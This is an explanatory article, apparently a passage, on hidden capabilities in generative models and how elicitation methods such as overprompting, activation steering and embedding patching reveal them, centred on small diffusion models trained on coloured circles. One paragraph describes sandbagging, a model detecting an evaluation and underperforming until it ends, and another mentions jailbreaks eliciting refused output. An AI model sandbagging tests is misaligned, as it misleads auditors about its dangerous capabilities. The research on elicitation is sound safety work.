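# Capabilities of generative models that ordinary prompts miss, and how they are elicited

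## What it means for a model to have a capability it does not show

A generative model is a computer program that has learned from many examples to produce new text, images or sound of the same kind. Language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 write text, and diffusion models turn random noise into a picture through many small corrections. Testers find out what a model can do by giving it tasks and scoring the results, but the scores are sometimes misleading because the same model can fail a task when asked one way and do it well when asked another. A hidden, or latent, capability is a skill that the model has but the tester's requests do not bring out. Elicitation means using procedures that try to make a model show skills it already has.

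Developers rely on such tests when they decide whether a model is safe to release. If a model scores badly on questions about designing toxic molecules, it may be bad at chemistry, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, warn that a developer who fails to elicit a model's skills will underestimate the harm it could do, and may release it as a result.

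### The parts of a model

Language models and image generators are neural networks, which compute their outputs through long chains of simple arithmetic on weights and activations. The weights, often billions of them in a language model, store what the network has learned and stay the same from one request to the next. The activations are the intermediate results the network computes for a particular input. A researcher can therefore change a model's behaviour lastingly by altering its weights, or for a single run by altering its activations.

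A language model takes a text prompt as input. Software splits the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words), and the network scores every possible next token. A sampling procedure turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. An image generator takes a conditioning input, which is a list of numbers that represents the desired picture. In a commercial system, separate software computes this list from a typed description, but in a small experiment the researcher may set it by hand, with some numbers for colour and another for size.

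Training sets a model's weights in small steps. At each step, called a "gradient step", the training program compares the network's output on a few examples with the output it should have given, then shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training, which lets researchers examine the model as it was then. Fine-tuning is more training on a model that has finished its main training, usually with far fewer examples, or with rewards for good answers in place of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and testers use it to elicit skills.

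### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding

Greenblatt and colleagues give informal definitions, since they know of no rigorous ones. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not effectively supply the skill. In their example, translating single French words into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, because a model that knows no French could look the words up. The boundary is not sharp, since three worked translations mostly show the model what sort of answer the tester wants, but three thousand begin to serve as a dictionary.

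A capability is *hidden* from someone if a reasonable prompt would bring it out but that person does not know the prompt. The same capability can therefore be hidden from an outside auditor but not from an engineer who knows the right prompt.

As Greenblatt and colleagues point out, these definitions make it very hard to prove that a model lacks a capability. A tester can show that a model has a capability by finding one reasonable prompt under which it does well, but showing that the model lacks it would require ruling out every reasonable prompt, and there are more of those than anyone could try. A hundred failed prompts therefore give only a lower bound on what the model can do, which another prompt might raise.

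The definition of possession deals only in prompts, and deliberately so. It covers what someone could exploit through an API, the connection over which customers send prompts to a model on the developer's computers. It leaves out skills that a little fine-tuning would bring out for someone who holds the weights. Other researchers draw the lines elsewhere. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if the model's average score, over a whole range of questions $q$ and prompt wordings $p$, stays clearly above some baseline $\tau$:

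$$\mathbb{E}_{q,p}\left[m(M;q,p)\right] \geq \tau$$

Here $m$ is the score of model $M$ on one question under one wording, so one lucky wording is not enough. It then separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering (changing the model's activations during a run) can bring out, from absent ones, which the model can acquire only through training.

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, also define a capability without specifying how the model must be asked to show it. Under their definition, an image generator can alter colour if it can take any class of pictures from its training, such as blue circles, and produce the class that differs only in colour, such as red circles. The choice of definition matters when changing a model's activations produces a picture that no known prompt produces. This shows that the model has the capability under Park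 and colleagues' definition, but does not prove it under a strict reading of the prompt-based definition.

### Competence and performance

Linguists face the same problem when they study people. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in concrete situations. Memory limits, distraction and errors fill recorded speech with false starts and changes of plan, so linguists have to infer the underlying rules from a faulty record. Park and colleagues give the example of a bilingual person who speaks her main language unless she has to use the other. An observer who never gives her a reason to switch will not hear the second language.

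A model's performance can overstate or understate its competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, contrast a student who passes by cheating with one who knows the material but fails from nerves. They define performance as how closely behaviour matches some standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions, so neither term presupposes knowledge in the human sense. In their view, language model researchers use the distinction almost only to discount good scores, and seldom ask whether a bad score has a cause outside the skill being tested. The cause can be inside the network, as when small networks that learn modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock face) contain a general method for it but answers memorised earlier in training still interfere with the output.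 The cause can also be the test set-up. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of comparisons in which human participants get instructions and practice trials but the model gets only the question.

Researchers debate what "competence" would refer to in a language model. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes that it refers to the probabilities the model assigns to strings of text, and treats the model's answers to questions as performance. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a pair of sentences that shows the difference, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". A tester can ask the model which sentence is better English, or check which one the model assigns a higher probability. A model may assign the grammatical sentence a higher probability but answer the question incorrectly, since judging grammar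 is a different task from following it. The proposal suits skills that consist of preferring one string over another, but it helps less with writing a computer program, where the tester seldom has a single correct string to compare.

### Would the model succeed if it tried?

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from what they take to be the working definition in machine learning: a model can do a task if there is some set of conditions under which it does the task reliably. The prompt-based definition of possession is similar. They object that reliable success can be a coincidence. They imagine a man who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake because he remembers seeing the same vases with their labels. He could not do this with a new vase. Similarly, BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of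 whether a conclusion follows from given premises, largely by using rules of thumb such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell once researchers wrote examples on which those rules give the wrong answer.

Harding and Sharadin adapt an old idea about human ability, that a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. On their account, a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, its output reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of that output is that the model was aiming at the task. They call this aiming "trying" for convenience and claim nothing about intentions. Their behavioural test for trying requires the output to change when the tester alters something that matters to the task, and to stay the same when the tester alters something that does not. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 +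 34?" If it is trying to add, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model instructed to answer 57 to every question fails the first check. A model can also try without succeeding, since one whose sums always came out one too high would pass both checks and get every sum wrong.

An evaluator who follows this account asks many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the answers that do not count as attempts, and scores the rest. Refusals therefore no longer count as wrong answers. If few attempts remain, the score is based on little evidence. Harding and Sharadin also concede that their test will not fit every skill. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input matters to the task, so the second check cannot be applied. They suggest that in such cases researchers may have to look at what the network computes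 internally.

The account must also specify what "the model" is. Harding and Sharadin identify it with the network alone, its weights and architecture, and treat the prompt's wording, the sampling procedure and any surrounding software as background conditions. A model behind a perfect content filter therefore keeps its capability to write malicious code, although the product customers use lacks it.

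The two accounts can disagree about a model whose safety training has worked perfectly. Suppose a developer trains a model so thoroughly against hate speech that no prompt gets it to attempt any. Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, the model lacks the capability because no prompt elicits it. Under Harding and Sharadin's account, the model may well have it, since it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin consider this a problem for their account because it seems natural to say that the training removed the ability, though they doubt whether "if it tried, it would succeed" is definitely true or false in such a case. They mention a possible repair, which is to also require that some action leading to the result be practically available to the model. For a language model, this means having some real probability of producing the text. With this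 requirement, the model lacks the capability on both accounts. Someone with the weights might still get hate speech from the model by fine-tuning it, but that would leave open whether the fine-tuning had revived an old skill or taught a new one.

### Why a capability stays hidden

Failures that look the same on a score sheet can have different causes, and the cure for one may do nothing for another.

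When a model doesn't show a capability it has, the cause is often the prompt or the scoring. GPT-4 appeared to get worse at a coding task between two updates, but Harding and Sharadin cite work that traced the drop to a superficial change in how the model formatted its code, which the scoring method could not handle. A prompt that demands an immediate answer also hides a capability when the model would have succeeded by writing out its intermediate steps first (chain-of-thought prompting).

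A model may also have a skill before it has learned to connect the input to it. Park and colleagues trained small image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for a small blue one. Partway through training, a generator can already control colour and size separately, but the input for "small and blue" still produces the wrong picture. Repeating the ordinary prompt doesn't help, because the network translates its input incorrectly.

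Later training can hide a skill that a model learned earlier. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developer fine-tunes the model towards the kind they prefer. A model trained this way will refuse to write hate speech in most settings, but a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get round the refusal, can still elicit it. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the training changes how often the model tries but has little effect on how often it succeeds when it does try. Greenblatt and colleagues point to growing evidence that many methods meant to remove dangerous capabilities also only hide them.

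A capability may also go unseen because of deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. Greenblatt and colleagues consider two versions. A developer might hide a model's skills from auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' high emissions. Or the model might detect an evaluation and behave harmlessly until it ends. A tester who changes the wording but leaves the signs of a test in place may then get the same low score every time.

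## How a small image generator learns concepts, and in what order

Skills that ordinary prompts do not yet elicit are easiest to study in a model trained on pictures the researchers made themselves, because they know exactly what it could have learned from. Park and colleagues used an image generator small enough to train in about twenty minutes on one graphics processor. Throughout training, they prompted it for a kind of picture that was not in its training set and recorded how the results changed.

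### The circle experiment

A diffusion model learns by removing noise from pictures. The training program adds random noise to a picture and gives the network the noisy version along with the conditioning input. The network estimates the noise. Its error is the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise, averaged over the pixels, and training reduces this error. To make a new picture, software starts from pure noise and subtracts the network's estimates a little at a time.

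Park and colleagues' model generates pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Its conditioning input has one number for a circle's size and three for its colour (the amounts of red, green and blue, from 0 to 1), so no other software has to interpret a text prompt and possibly misread it. The training set holds 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles, at random positions. The model is tested on drawing small blue circles. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) calls such a combination "compositionally out-of-distribution", meaning that each value occurs somewhere in the training set but the combination does not.

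Park and colleagues used a separate network, the classifier, to identify colour and size in the generated pictures. They trained it on pictures from the same drawing program until it made no mistakes on held-out pictures. They then averaged its outputs over 32 generated pictures and five training runs, each with different random starting weights and new data.

### Concept space and concept signal

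Park and colleagues assume that a process $G$ turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a picture, and that each number controls one concept independently of the others. The *concept space* is the set of all such lists. When only colour and size vary, it is a square with colour along one side, size along the other and one class of circle at each corner. The classifier places each generated picture in this square. If it rates a picture 90% likely to be small and 20% likely to be blue, the picture sits near the small red corner. The average position of a checkpoint's pictures is a point in the square, and successive checkpoints trace a path.

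In this space, a model has the capability to alter a concept if it can move from any training class's corner to the adjacent corner in that concept's direction. Small blue circles differ from small red ones only in colour and from large blue ones only in size, so this one test class can be used to test the capabilities to alter both colour and size.

The *concept signal* measures how much the picture changes when one of the numbers changes:

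$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

For a strong colour signal, Park and colleagues centred the reds on the RGB values (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and the blues on (0.1, 0.1, 0.9), so the red and blue values of a coloured pixel each differ by 0.8 between the two classes. For a weak signal they used (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), which differ by only 0.2 in the same channels. They also narrowed the range of shades within each class in proportion. Otherwise the weak-signal classes would have been closer together relative to their spread, and the model might have produced the new class by going only slightly beyond the shades in its training data.

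The squared training error suggests why a larger concept signal should speed up learning. A network that doesn't use the colour number gets the coloured pixels wrong, and a colour difference four times as large produces about sixteen times as much error. Learning to use the colour number then reduces the error more. Park and colleagues defined learning speed as one divided by the number of gradient steps the model needs to reach 80% accuracy on small blue circles. The speed rose with the colour signal when they varied the colours, and with the size signal when they varied the sizes. It fell when they left the colour out of some training prompts. Nobody can compute the concept signals for a collection of photographs, because the process $G$ behind the photographs is unknown.

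### Concept memorisation and the sudden turn

When asked for a small blue circle, the model at first gets only the easier concept right and takes the other from a class it was trained on. If size has the stronger signal, it produces small red circles, and if colour does, it produces large blue ones. Park and colleagues call this *concept memorisation*, meaning that the output for an unseen combination leans towards the training class that shares its stronger concept.

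Later the path turns sharply and heads for the small blue corner. If one signal is much stronger than the other, the path first runs very close to the wrong corner, and the model takes longer to produce the new combination. A developer who stopped training before the turn would have a generator that produces familiar pictures in response to unfamiliar requests. The developer could not tell from the usual error and accuracy curves how close the model was to changing, because neither curve shows a clear mark at the turn. Park and colleagues intervened on the network's inputs and activations, and concluded from the results that its hidden control of colour and size begins at this turn.

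### A moving target

To describe the path, Park and colleagues imagine that the model's output chases a target, and that the target itself moves from the wrong class to the right one:

$$d(t) = z_{\text{start}} + \frac{z_{\text{goal}} - z_{\text{start}}}{1 + e^{-(t - t_0)}}$$

Suppose size has the stronger signal. The target starts at "small and red" and ends at "small and blue", so only its colour value changes, from 0 to 1. That value is about 0.12 two time units before $t_0$, 0.5 at $t_0$, and $1/(1 + e^{-2})$, or about 0.88, two units after, so most of the change happens in a short stretch of training.

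The output follows the target at a different speed for each concept:

$$\frac{dz_{\text{colour}}}{dt} = \frac{d(t) - z_{\text{colour}}}{a}, \qquad \frac{dz_{\text{size}}}{dt} = a\,(1 - z_{\text{size}})$$

Here $d(t)$ stands for the colour part of the target, and $a$ depends on the gap between the two signals. If $a$ is greater than 1, size settles quickly while colour lags, so the path runs towards the small red corner and bends away once the colour target has moved. (The equation that Park and colleagues printed appears to contain two slips, which the version here corrects. It has this case under a stronger colour signal, against their own text, and it subtracts $t_0$ twice.)

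The simulated paths look much like the measured ones, but Park and colleagues set the initial, incorrect target and the time of the switch by hand. The equations therefore describe the paths without explaining why a network first moves toward a small red circle or why it later changes direction.

### A solvable model of the detour

Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, derive a bent path from the mathematics of training. They train very simple networks to copy points rather than generate images. Copying can stand in for image generation because a perfect classifier, applied to a good generator's output, returns the concept values that went in, so in concept space the generator's job is to copy its input. The training points form clusters, one for each concept, and the cluster for concept $k$ lies at a distance $\mu_k$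 along its own axis. The test point combines all these distances, and no cluster covers it. The distance $\mu_k$ represents the concept signal, and the spread of the points along the axis, $\sigma_k$, represents the variety of the data. Park and colleagues use the same letter, $\sigma$, for the concept signal.

For a network with a single layer of weights that starts near zero, the output for the test point along axis $k$ is approximately

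$$\mu_k\left(1 - e^{-a_k t}\right), \qquad a_k = \sigma_k^2 + \frac{\mu_k^2}{s}$$

where $s$ is the number of clusters. Take two concepts, a weak one called colour at distance 1 and a strong one called size at distance 2, each with a spread of 0.05. The rates $a_k$ come to about 0.5 and 2. At time 1 the network has covered about 40% of the way on colour and 87% on size, so its path bulges towards the stronger concept. More varied data also raise the rate, and in Yang and colleagues' experiments enough variety in the weaker concept let the network learn it first. The formula explains the order of learning and the slow finish, but each output only ever rises, so the path can't double back.

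Yang and colleagues study a two-layer network whose weights multiply together into a small table of numbers. For two concepts, size and colour, one number carries the size input to the size output, another does the same for colour, and a third, the leak, carries each input into the other output. The network copies its input perfectly when the size and colour numbers are 1 and the leak is 0. All three start tiny and at first grow exponentially, at rates of about 4 for size, 2.5 for the leak and 1 for colour, so the leak becomes larger than the colour number.

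If the leak starts out positive, the size input also pushes up the colour output. The path heads for the test point, and the network seems to be generalising when it has hardly learned to copy colour. Under the same equations, the leak's growth rate falls from about +2.5 to about −0.75 as the size number approaches 1. The leak then shrinks, which lowers the colour output and turns the path towards the training cluster for size. The colour number becomes large enough to bring the path round to the test point only after this turn. The error on the unseen combination falls, rises and falls again, while the error on the training points falls throughout.

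Yang and colleagues then found this pattern in a diffusion model trained on the circles. The path bent for a while towards the stronger concept, the error on small blue circles fell, rose and fell again, and changing the contrast between red and blue reversed the order of learning. The theory had predicted the rise in error, so it does more than describe known curves. But its assumptions are narrow: the networks are linear, the starting weights are very small, and the signals differ clearly in strength. With 64 input dimensions instead of two, the path slowed but no longer bent.

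A network can also get stuck when the assumptions fail. If the leak starts too large, or the signals are too similar, the leak can suppress a concept's own number before that number has grown. The network then never produces the full combination, however long it trains. Its score on the unseen class may match that of a network that has not reached the turn yet.

### Why a product of skills looks sudden

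An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers is relevant to how abrupt such learning is. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) used the circle set-up but also varied shape, so the model had to draw circles or triangles, red or blue, large or small. They trained it on four of the eight combinations and sorted the rest by *concept distance*, the number of concepts in which a combination differs from the nearest training class. The model mastered the training classes first, then the combinations at distance 1, and finally the small blue triangle at distance 2. By the fourth pass through the data, it drew roughly the right shapes and sizes but kept drawing nearly everything red, the most common colour in the training set. It learned to draw blue at around the twentieth pass for combinations at distance 1 and at around the fortieth for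 the small blue triangle.

Accuracy on the small blue triangle rose sharply at the end, partly because Okawa and colleagues compute the score by multiplying the classifiers' probabilities for shape, colour and size. Suppose shape and size are already at 0.99 and colour rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The average of the three rises from 0.69 to 0.96, which looks like steady progress, but the product rises from 0.10 to 0.88. The product is the fairer measure of the task, since a red triangle doesn't count as a blue one, but it doesn't show how much the model had learned before the jump.

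Okawa and colleagues also give a formula for tasks that need several skills at once. If a model has a chance $p$ of acquiring each of $n$ skills at every time step, independently, and never forgets one, the chance that it has all of them by time $t$ is

$$P = \left(1 - (1-p)^t\right)^n$$

With $p$ set at 5%, a task that needs four skills stays out of reach for much longer than one that needs a single skill, and then catches up:

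| Time steps | One skill | Four skills together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 3% |
| 20 | 64% | 17% |
| 40 | 87% | 58% |
| 80 | 98% | 94% |

The delay grows slowly with the number of skills. Reaching a 90% chance of success takes 45 steps for one skill, 72 for four and 98 for sixteen. Okawa and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why large models seem to gain abilities all at once. But the formula assumes the skills are independent, and in Yang and colleagues' two-layer network the growth of one concept holds back another. Multiplication also can't explain the turn that Park and colleagues found, because their plot keeps colour and size on separate axes.

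The make-up of the training set also mattered. The model started learning to change colour with about ten pictures of large blue circles, but it learned to change shape only once the number of large red triangles reached a higher threshold. In another trial, Okawa and colleagues chose training classes that confounded the concepts, and the model drew triangles when the input specified circles. Fine-tuning on one of the missing classes did not fix the error and sometimes overwrote concepts the model had already learned.

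### Faces, scenes and larger models

Results on photographs are less clear. Park and colleagues repeated their experiment on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, training on 30,000 pictures each of unsmiling men, smiling men and unsmiling women, and withholding smiling women. Outputs for the withheld combination first resembled unsmiling women, and later their path turned, as it had with the circles. In the main text they count this as successful generalisation, but in the appendix they report that the model had not fully generalised after two million gradient steps, a hundred times as many as in the circle runs. The photographs therefore support the early part of the account (memorisation, then a turn) better than the generalisation that is meant to follow. Okawa and colleagues had also tried CelebA, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the concepts. Concept distance mostly predicted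 the order of learning, but the model learned one unseen combination before some of the training classes, which they attributed to the larger number of women in the data.

Park and colleagues expect that a model with enough training will separate its concepts and produce new combinations. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In its experiments, accuracy levelled off for both seen and unseen combinations, and longer training did not help. Replacing the prompt encoder with a fixed one that kept the concepts separate did not help much either, so the prompt's encoding was not the only cause.

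The choice of training combinations may explain some of the difference. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) finds that the number of distinct combinations in the training set matters more than the number of pictures. The circle experiment was easy by that standard because its training set covered three of the four possible combinations.

The structure of the trained network also matters. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) tested whether models could draw scenes with more objects than any training picture contained. In the models that succeeded, the correction to each pixel depended on only a few other pixels and a few parts of the conditioning input. Forcing this pattern on a model that had failed made it succeed. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, though it concerns the number of objects,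 not their colour or size.

The order of learning probably depends on more than signal strength. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (Bardone, Merger and Goldt, 2026) shows that diffusion models trained on natural images learn relations between pairs of pixels before relations among larger groups. It also proves, in a simplified model, that the number of examples needed to learn pairwise relations grows in proportion to the input size, while the number needed for more complex relations generally grows at least as the cube of the input size. A concept that depends on complex patterns could therefore be learned late even if it changes many pixels.

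The timing may also be less regular in other kinds of model. Park and colleagues found that the turn came at nearly the same number of steps regardless of the random starting weights, and liken it to a phase transition, such as water freezing at a fixed temperature. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports equally abrupt gains in language models, but their timing varied with the starting weights, and larger models acquired the capabilities earlier and more often.

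## Reaching a skill before prompts can: interventions in image generators

In the circle experiment, the path of the generated pictures turns towards the small blue corner some time before an ordinary request for a small blue circle produces one. Park and colleagues suspected that at the turn the network can already set colour and size separately, and that the request fails because the network translates it badly. To test this, they saved checkpoints throughout training and tried other ways of getting small blue circles from the same weights. In the ordinary request, which they call *naive prompting*, the tester enters the values for "small" and "blue" used in the training data.

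The chosen runs had a weak colour signal. Ordinary blue had red, green and blue values of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), which is a bluish grey. Before the turn, the request mostly produced small red circles.

### Three ways round the plain prompt

*Overprompting* exaggerates the input. Park and colleagues tried five colours, raising the blue value from 0.6 through 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 to 0.95 while lowering the red and green values together from 0.4 to 0.05. They reported the best accuracy among the five for colour and size together. Because the first colour is the ordinary input, overprompting can score below naive prompting only through chance differences in the starting noise. The last colour is far bluer than anything in the training set. Its red and blue values each differ from those of ordinary red by 0.55, compared with 0.2 for ordinary blue, so the requested colour change is 2.75 times as large.

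A *linear latent intervention* changes the network's internal numbers during a run. A small module in the network converts the input values into a longer list of numbers, the embedding, and the layers that do the drawing work from that. Call the embedding of the plain request $h$. Park and colleagues enter a very strong blue, (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), and record its embedding, $u$. They then work out how much of $h$ already lies in the direction of $u$:

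$$h_{\text{blue}} = \frac{h \cdot u}{u \cdot u}\,u$$

They build $h_{\text{large}}$ in the same way, from an input with the size set to 0.7, and combine the pieces:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, h_{\text{blue}} - \beta\, h_{\text{large}}$$

The drawing layers receive $h'$ in place of $h$. Suppose the blue and large directions are at right angles, and $h$ has 2 units along blue and 1 along large. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the new embedding has 6 units of blue and half a unit of large. With $\beta = 1$, the large part disappears. Park and colleagues tried 0.1, 1, 2 and 4 for $\alpha$ and 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for $\beta$. They correctly describe this as an intervention on activations, but it happens just after the input.

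In *embedding patching*, Park and colleagues take the embedding module from the last checkpoint of a run, put it into an earlier checkpoint of the same run, and enter the usual, unmodified values for "small" and "blue". If a small blue circle appears, the earlier checkpoint's drawing layers could already produce one from a good embedding, and the checkpoint lacked only a module that made such embeddings.

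### What happened in the five runs

Park and colleagues repeated the experiment in five runs with different random seeds. Under naive prompting, some runs reached nearly 100% accuracy on small blue circles after about 8,000 gradient steps, and others failed. Overprompting and the latent intervention worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps, with little variation between seeds. Both methods reached 50% accuracy at about the step where the path turns, for different seeds and different strengths of the colour signal.

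Embedding patching gave less consistent results. In the main text, Park and colleagues report that if a run's final checkpoint responds to naive prompting, patching its embedding module into earlier checkpoints makes them respond too, from about the time the other two methods start to work. But in the appendix, they report that patching worked at that time for some seeds and not others, and they conclude only that the module and the drawing layers "might" play separate roles in some runs. Some failures are to be expected, because the final module is unlikely to help if the final checkpoint still fails with naive prompting, but the appendix does not separate these failures from the others.

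From these results Park and colleagues divide training into two phases. In the first, the network learns to control colour and size separately, and so stops copying the nearest training class. In the second, it learns to translate the plain input into the form that this control needs. They hypothesise that generative models in general learn hidden capabilities suddenly and consistently during training, but that naive prompting may not elicit them. They also conjecture that the moment when plain prompts start to work, unlike the turn itself, "can be delayed arbitrarily".

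They ran a further check with *classifier-free guidance*, a standard technique for making an image generator follow its prompt more closely. During training, the program hides the conditioning input a fifth of the time (here by filling it with the value −1), so the network also learns to estimate noise without a request. When the network generates a picture, the software asks for both estimates at every step and exaggerates the difference between them:

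$$\hat{\epsilon} = f(x \mid \varnothing) + w\left[f(x \mid h) - f(x \mid \varnothing)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the network, $x$ is the noisy picture and $\varnothing$ is the hidden input. A weight $w$ of 1 gives the ordinary estimate, and a weight of 3 triples the effect of the request. Park and colleagues reasoned that if the skill had built up gradually, strong guidance would have magnified its early traces and smoothed out the turn. The turn remained and may even have become sharper, and guidance helped only after it. This fits the earlier account of memorisation. Before the turn, the request pushes the picture towards a small red circle, so strengthening that push moves the picture further in the wrong direction.

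### Missing words, hats and a released model

People captioning real pictures seldom write "red strawberry", because they take the colour for granted. Park and colleagues show a commercial-scale image generator that produces a red strawberry when the prompt specifies a yellow one. To study this, they trained their small generator on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, but hid the word "red" in some descriptions of the triangles. They then tested it by asking for a blue triangle, with no words hidden in the prompt.

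Hiding more words slowed the learning. It also changed where the learning ended, as the generated triangles went from blue through purple to red. Park and colleagues describe this with a colour target that slides from 1 (blue) to 0 (red) in proportion to the percentage hidden, $m$:

$$\text{colour target} = 1 - 0.01\,m$$

With half of the words hidden, the target is 0.5, or purple. At this level of masking, overprompting reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while naive prompting still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. This suggests that the purple triangle did not reflect the limit of the network's skill, because exaggerating the input would then have helped little. The equation describes what the network produces from a plain request, but is little help in predicting what else it can produce.

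Park and colleagues also trained a generator on the CelebA photographs, with gender and hats as the two concepts, and withheld women wearing hats. Naive prompting still failed to produce the missing combination after two million gradient steps, and the pictures ended up close to women without hats. Latent interventions did produce women in hats, and their accuracy began to rise at around 500,000 steps. In the circle runs, the plain prompt sometimes worked 2,000 steps after the interventions did, but here it still failed after another 1.5 million. The appendix gives directions and strengths only for the circles, however, so a reader cannot tell how many settings the researchers tried on the faces.

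In another experiment, they added a third concept, background colour. In one set-up, naive prompting had still not produced two of the unseen combinations after 80,000 steps. Because the paths of the pictures had turned sharply, they inferred that the network had already acquired the capability to change the background. They report no intervention on these runs, so the turn is the only evidence for the hidden skill, and the inference assumes what their other experiments set out to test.

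Finally, they tried overprompting on Stable Diffusion v1.4, a publicly released model that generates pictures from typed descriptions. Overprompting improved some unusual combinations. They call this a proof of concept and give example pictures but no success rates. The result shows that the effect can occur in a released model, but not how often it does.

### Does an intervention find the skill or supply it?

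The interventions fail before the turn, which is the best evidence that they don't paint the circle blue by themselves. If they did, their success would reveal nothing about what the network had learned. Park and colleagues applied the same directions and the same range of strengths to every checkpoint, so if adding a blue direction could turn any small circle blue, it would have worked at 3,000 steps as well as at 6,000. It also matters that the directions come from the network's own embedding of a strong blue, and that no picture of a small blue circle went into making them.

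The scoring favours the interventions, though. Naive prompting gets one attempt per checkpoint, while overprompting gets the best of five and the latent intervention gets the best of sixteen pairs of strengths. Some of the advantage is therefore luck. If every pair of strengths had a true success rate of 25% at producing the right circle, and each was scored on 32 pictures, the best of the sixteen would average about 39%. This effect is too small to turn a failing network into one with nearly perfect accuracy, but it could make a method seem to work at an earlier step. A significance test would not settle the matter for overprompting, because its five inputs include the plain one, so it can only match or beat naive prompting. Park and colleagues ran no significance tests because they considered most of their conclusions qualitative.

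Success is also easier because each concept has only two values. The classifier has to call every circle red or blue, and large or small, even if the intervention has produced a purple smudge. It made no mistakes on pictures from the drawing program, but pictures produced under intervention may look different. The experiments in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* guarded against this better. Their classifiers were trained partly on generated pictures and matched human labels on 96.6% of another 5,400. The experiments also counted a picture as a failure if a shape was missing or the number of colours was wrong. With photographs, a steering method can also replace the whole scene and still count as a success if the wanted attribute appears, as *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) points out. That paper therefore compares methods when they change the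 picture by the same amount, measured against an unsteered picture from the same prompt and noise. The problem matters less for the circles, which have little scene to replace, than for the women in hats.

Another possible explanation for many of the results is that the interventions amplify a weak, still-growing response rather than reveal a finished skill. Suppose that partway through training the network has learned only a third of the proper colour response for small circles. The plain prompt then moves the circle a third of the way from red to blue, and the classifier labels it red. The strongest overprompt specifies a change 2.75 times as large, which moves the circle about 92% of the way if the response is proportional, and the classifier labels it blue. Adding extra blue to the embedding has much the same effect. Two methods that amplify the response by similar amounts would also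 begin to work at similar times.

Of these results, embedding patching fits the weak-response explanation worst, because it magnifies nothing. It worked for only some seeds. In those runs, it shows that the drawing layers were ready before the module that feeds them, although the borrowed module had finished training. Measuring how blue the circles become at each input strength, not just which side of the line they fall on, would help separate the two explanations. A weak response would make the circles gradually bluer at every checkpoint, while the two-phase account predicts almost no change before the turn and a nearly full change soon after it.

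How much this matters depends on the definition of a capability. Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, a model has a capability if any reasonable prompt can elicit it without supplying the skill. An overprompt seems to qualify, since it only names a stronger blue. By that standard, the network has the skill at 6,000 steps, whether its colour control is finished or weak. Generating women in hats does not meet the standard so far, because only a change to the internal numbers has produced them, but it meets Park and colleagues' definition.

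Park and colleagues added blue because they knew that the network was getting the colour wrong. An auditor who suspects that a model is hiding something, but doesn't know what, wouldn't know which direction to add. This limits the method's use in audits, but it is no reason to doubt that the skill was there.

Park and colleagues also claim that no way of prompting the network will produce the right picture before the turn. Their evidence for this is weaker because it rests on the failure of the few methods they tried, and interventions can fail for reasons unrelated to what the network can do. For example, *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) describes an internal direction in a diffusion model that represents diagonal composition. Steering along it produced pictures with no consistent diagonals, but searching for a picture that strongly activates the direction produced clear slanting strokes.

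Park and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They study simple combinations of concepts, whereas real concepts often form hierarchies or describe relations between things. They also assume that concepts lie along straight lines in a vector space, which they consider at least partly justified. Most of their findings come from synthetic images, and they call for more work on real data.

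### Larger image and video models

*Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* tests whether steering a finished model can produce pictures that prompts cannot, given a known gap in the training data. Each training picture shows one coloured shape partly behind another, with a caption such as "a red triangle behind a green square". Starting from zero, the software adjusts the steering vector over 5,000 steps so that the network, with its weights frozen, predicts the noise well on pictures of the target. One version adds the vector to the text embedding, and another adds it at the network's narrowest layer.

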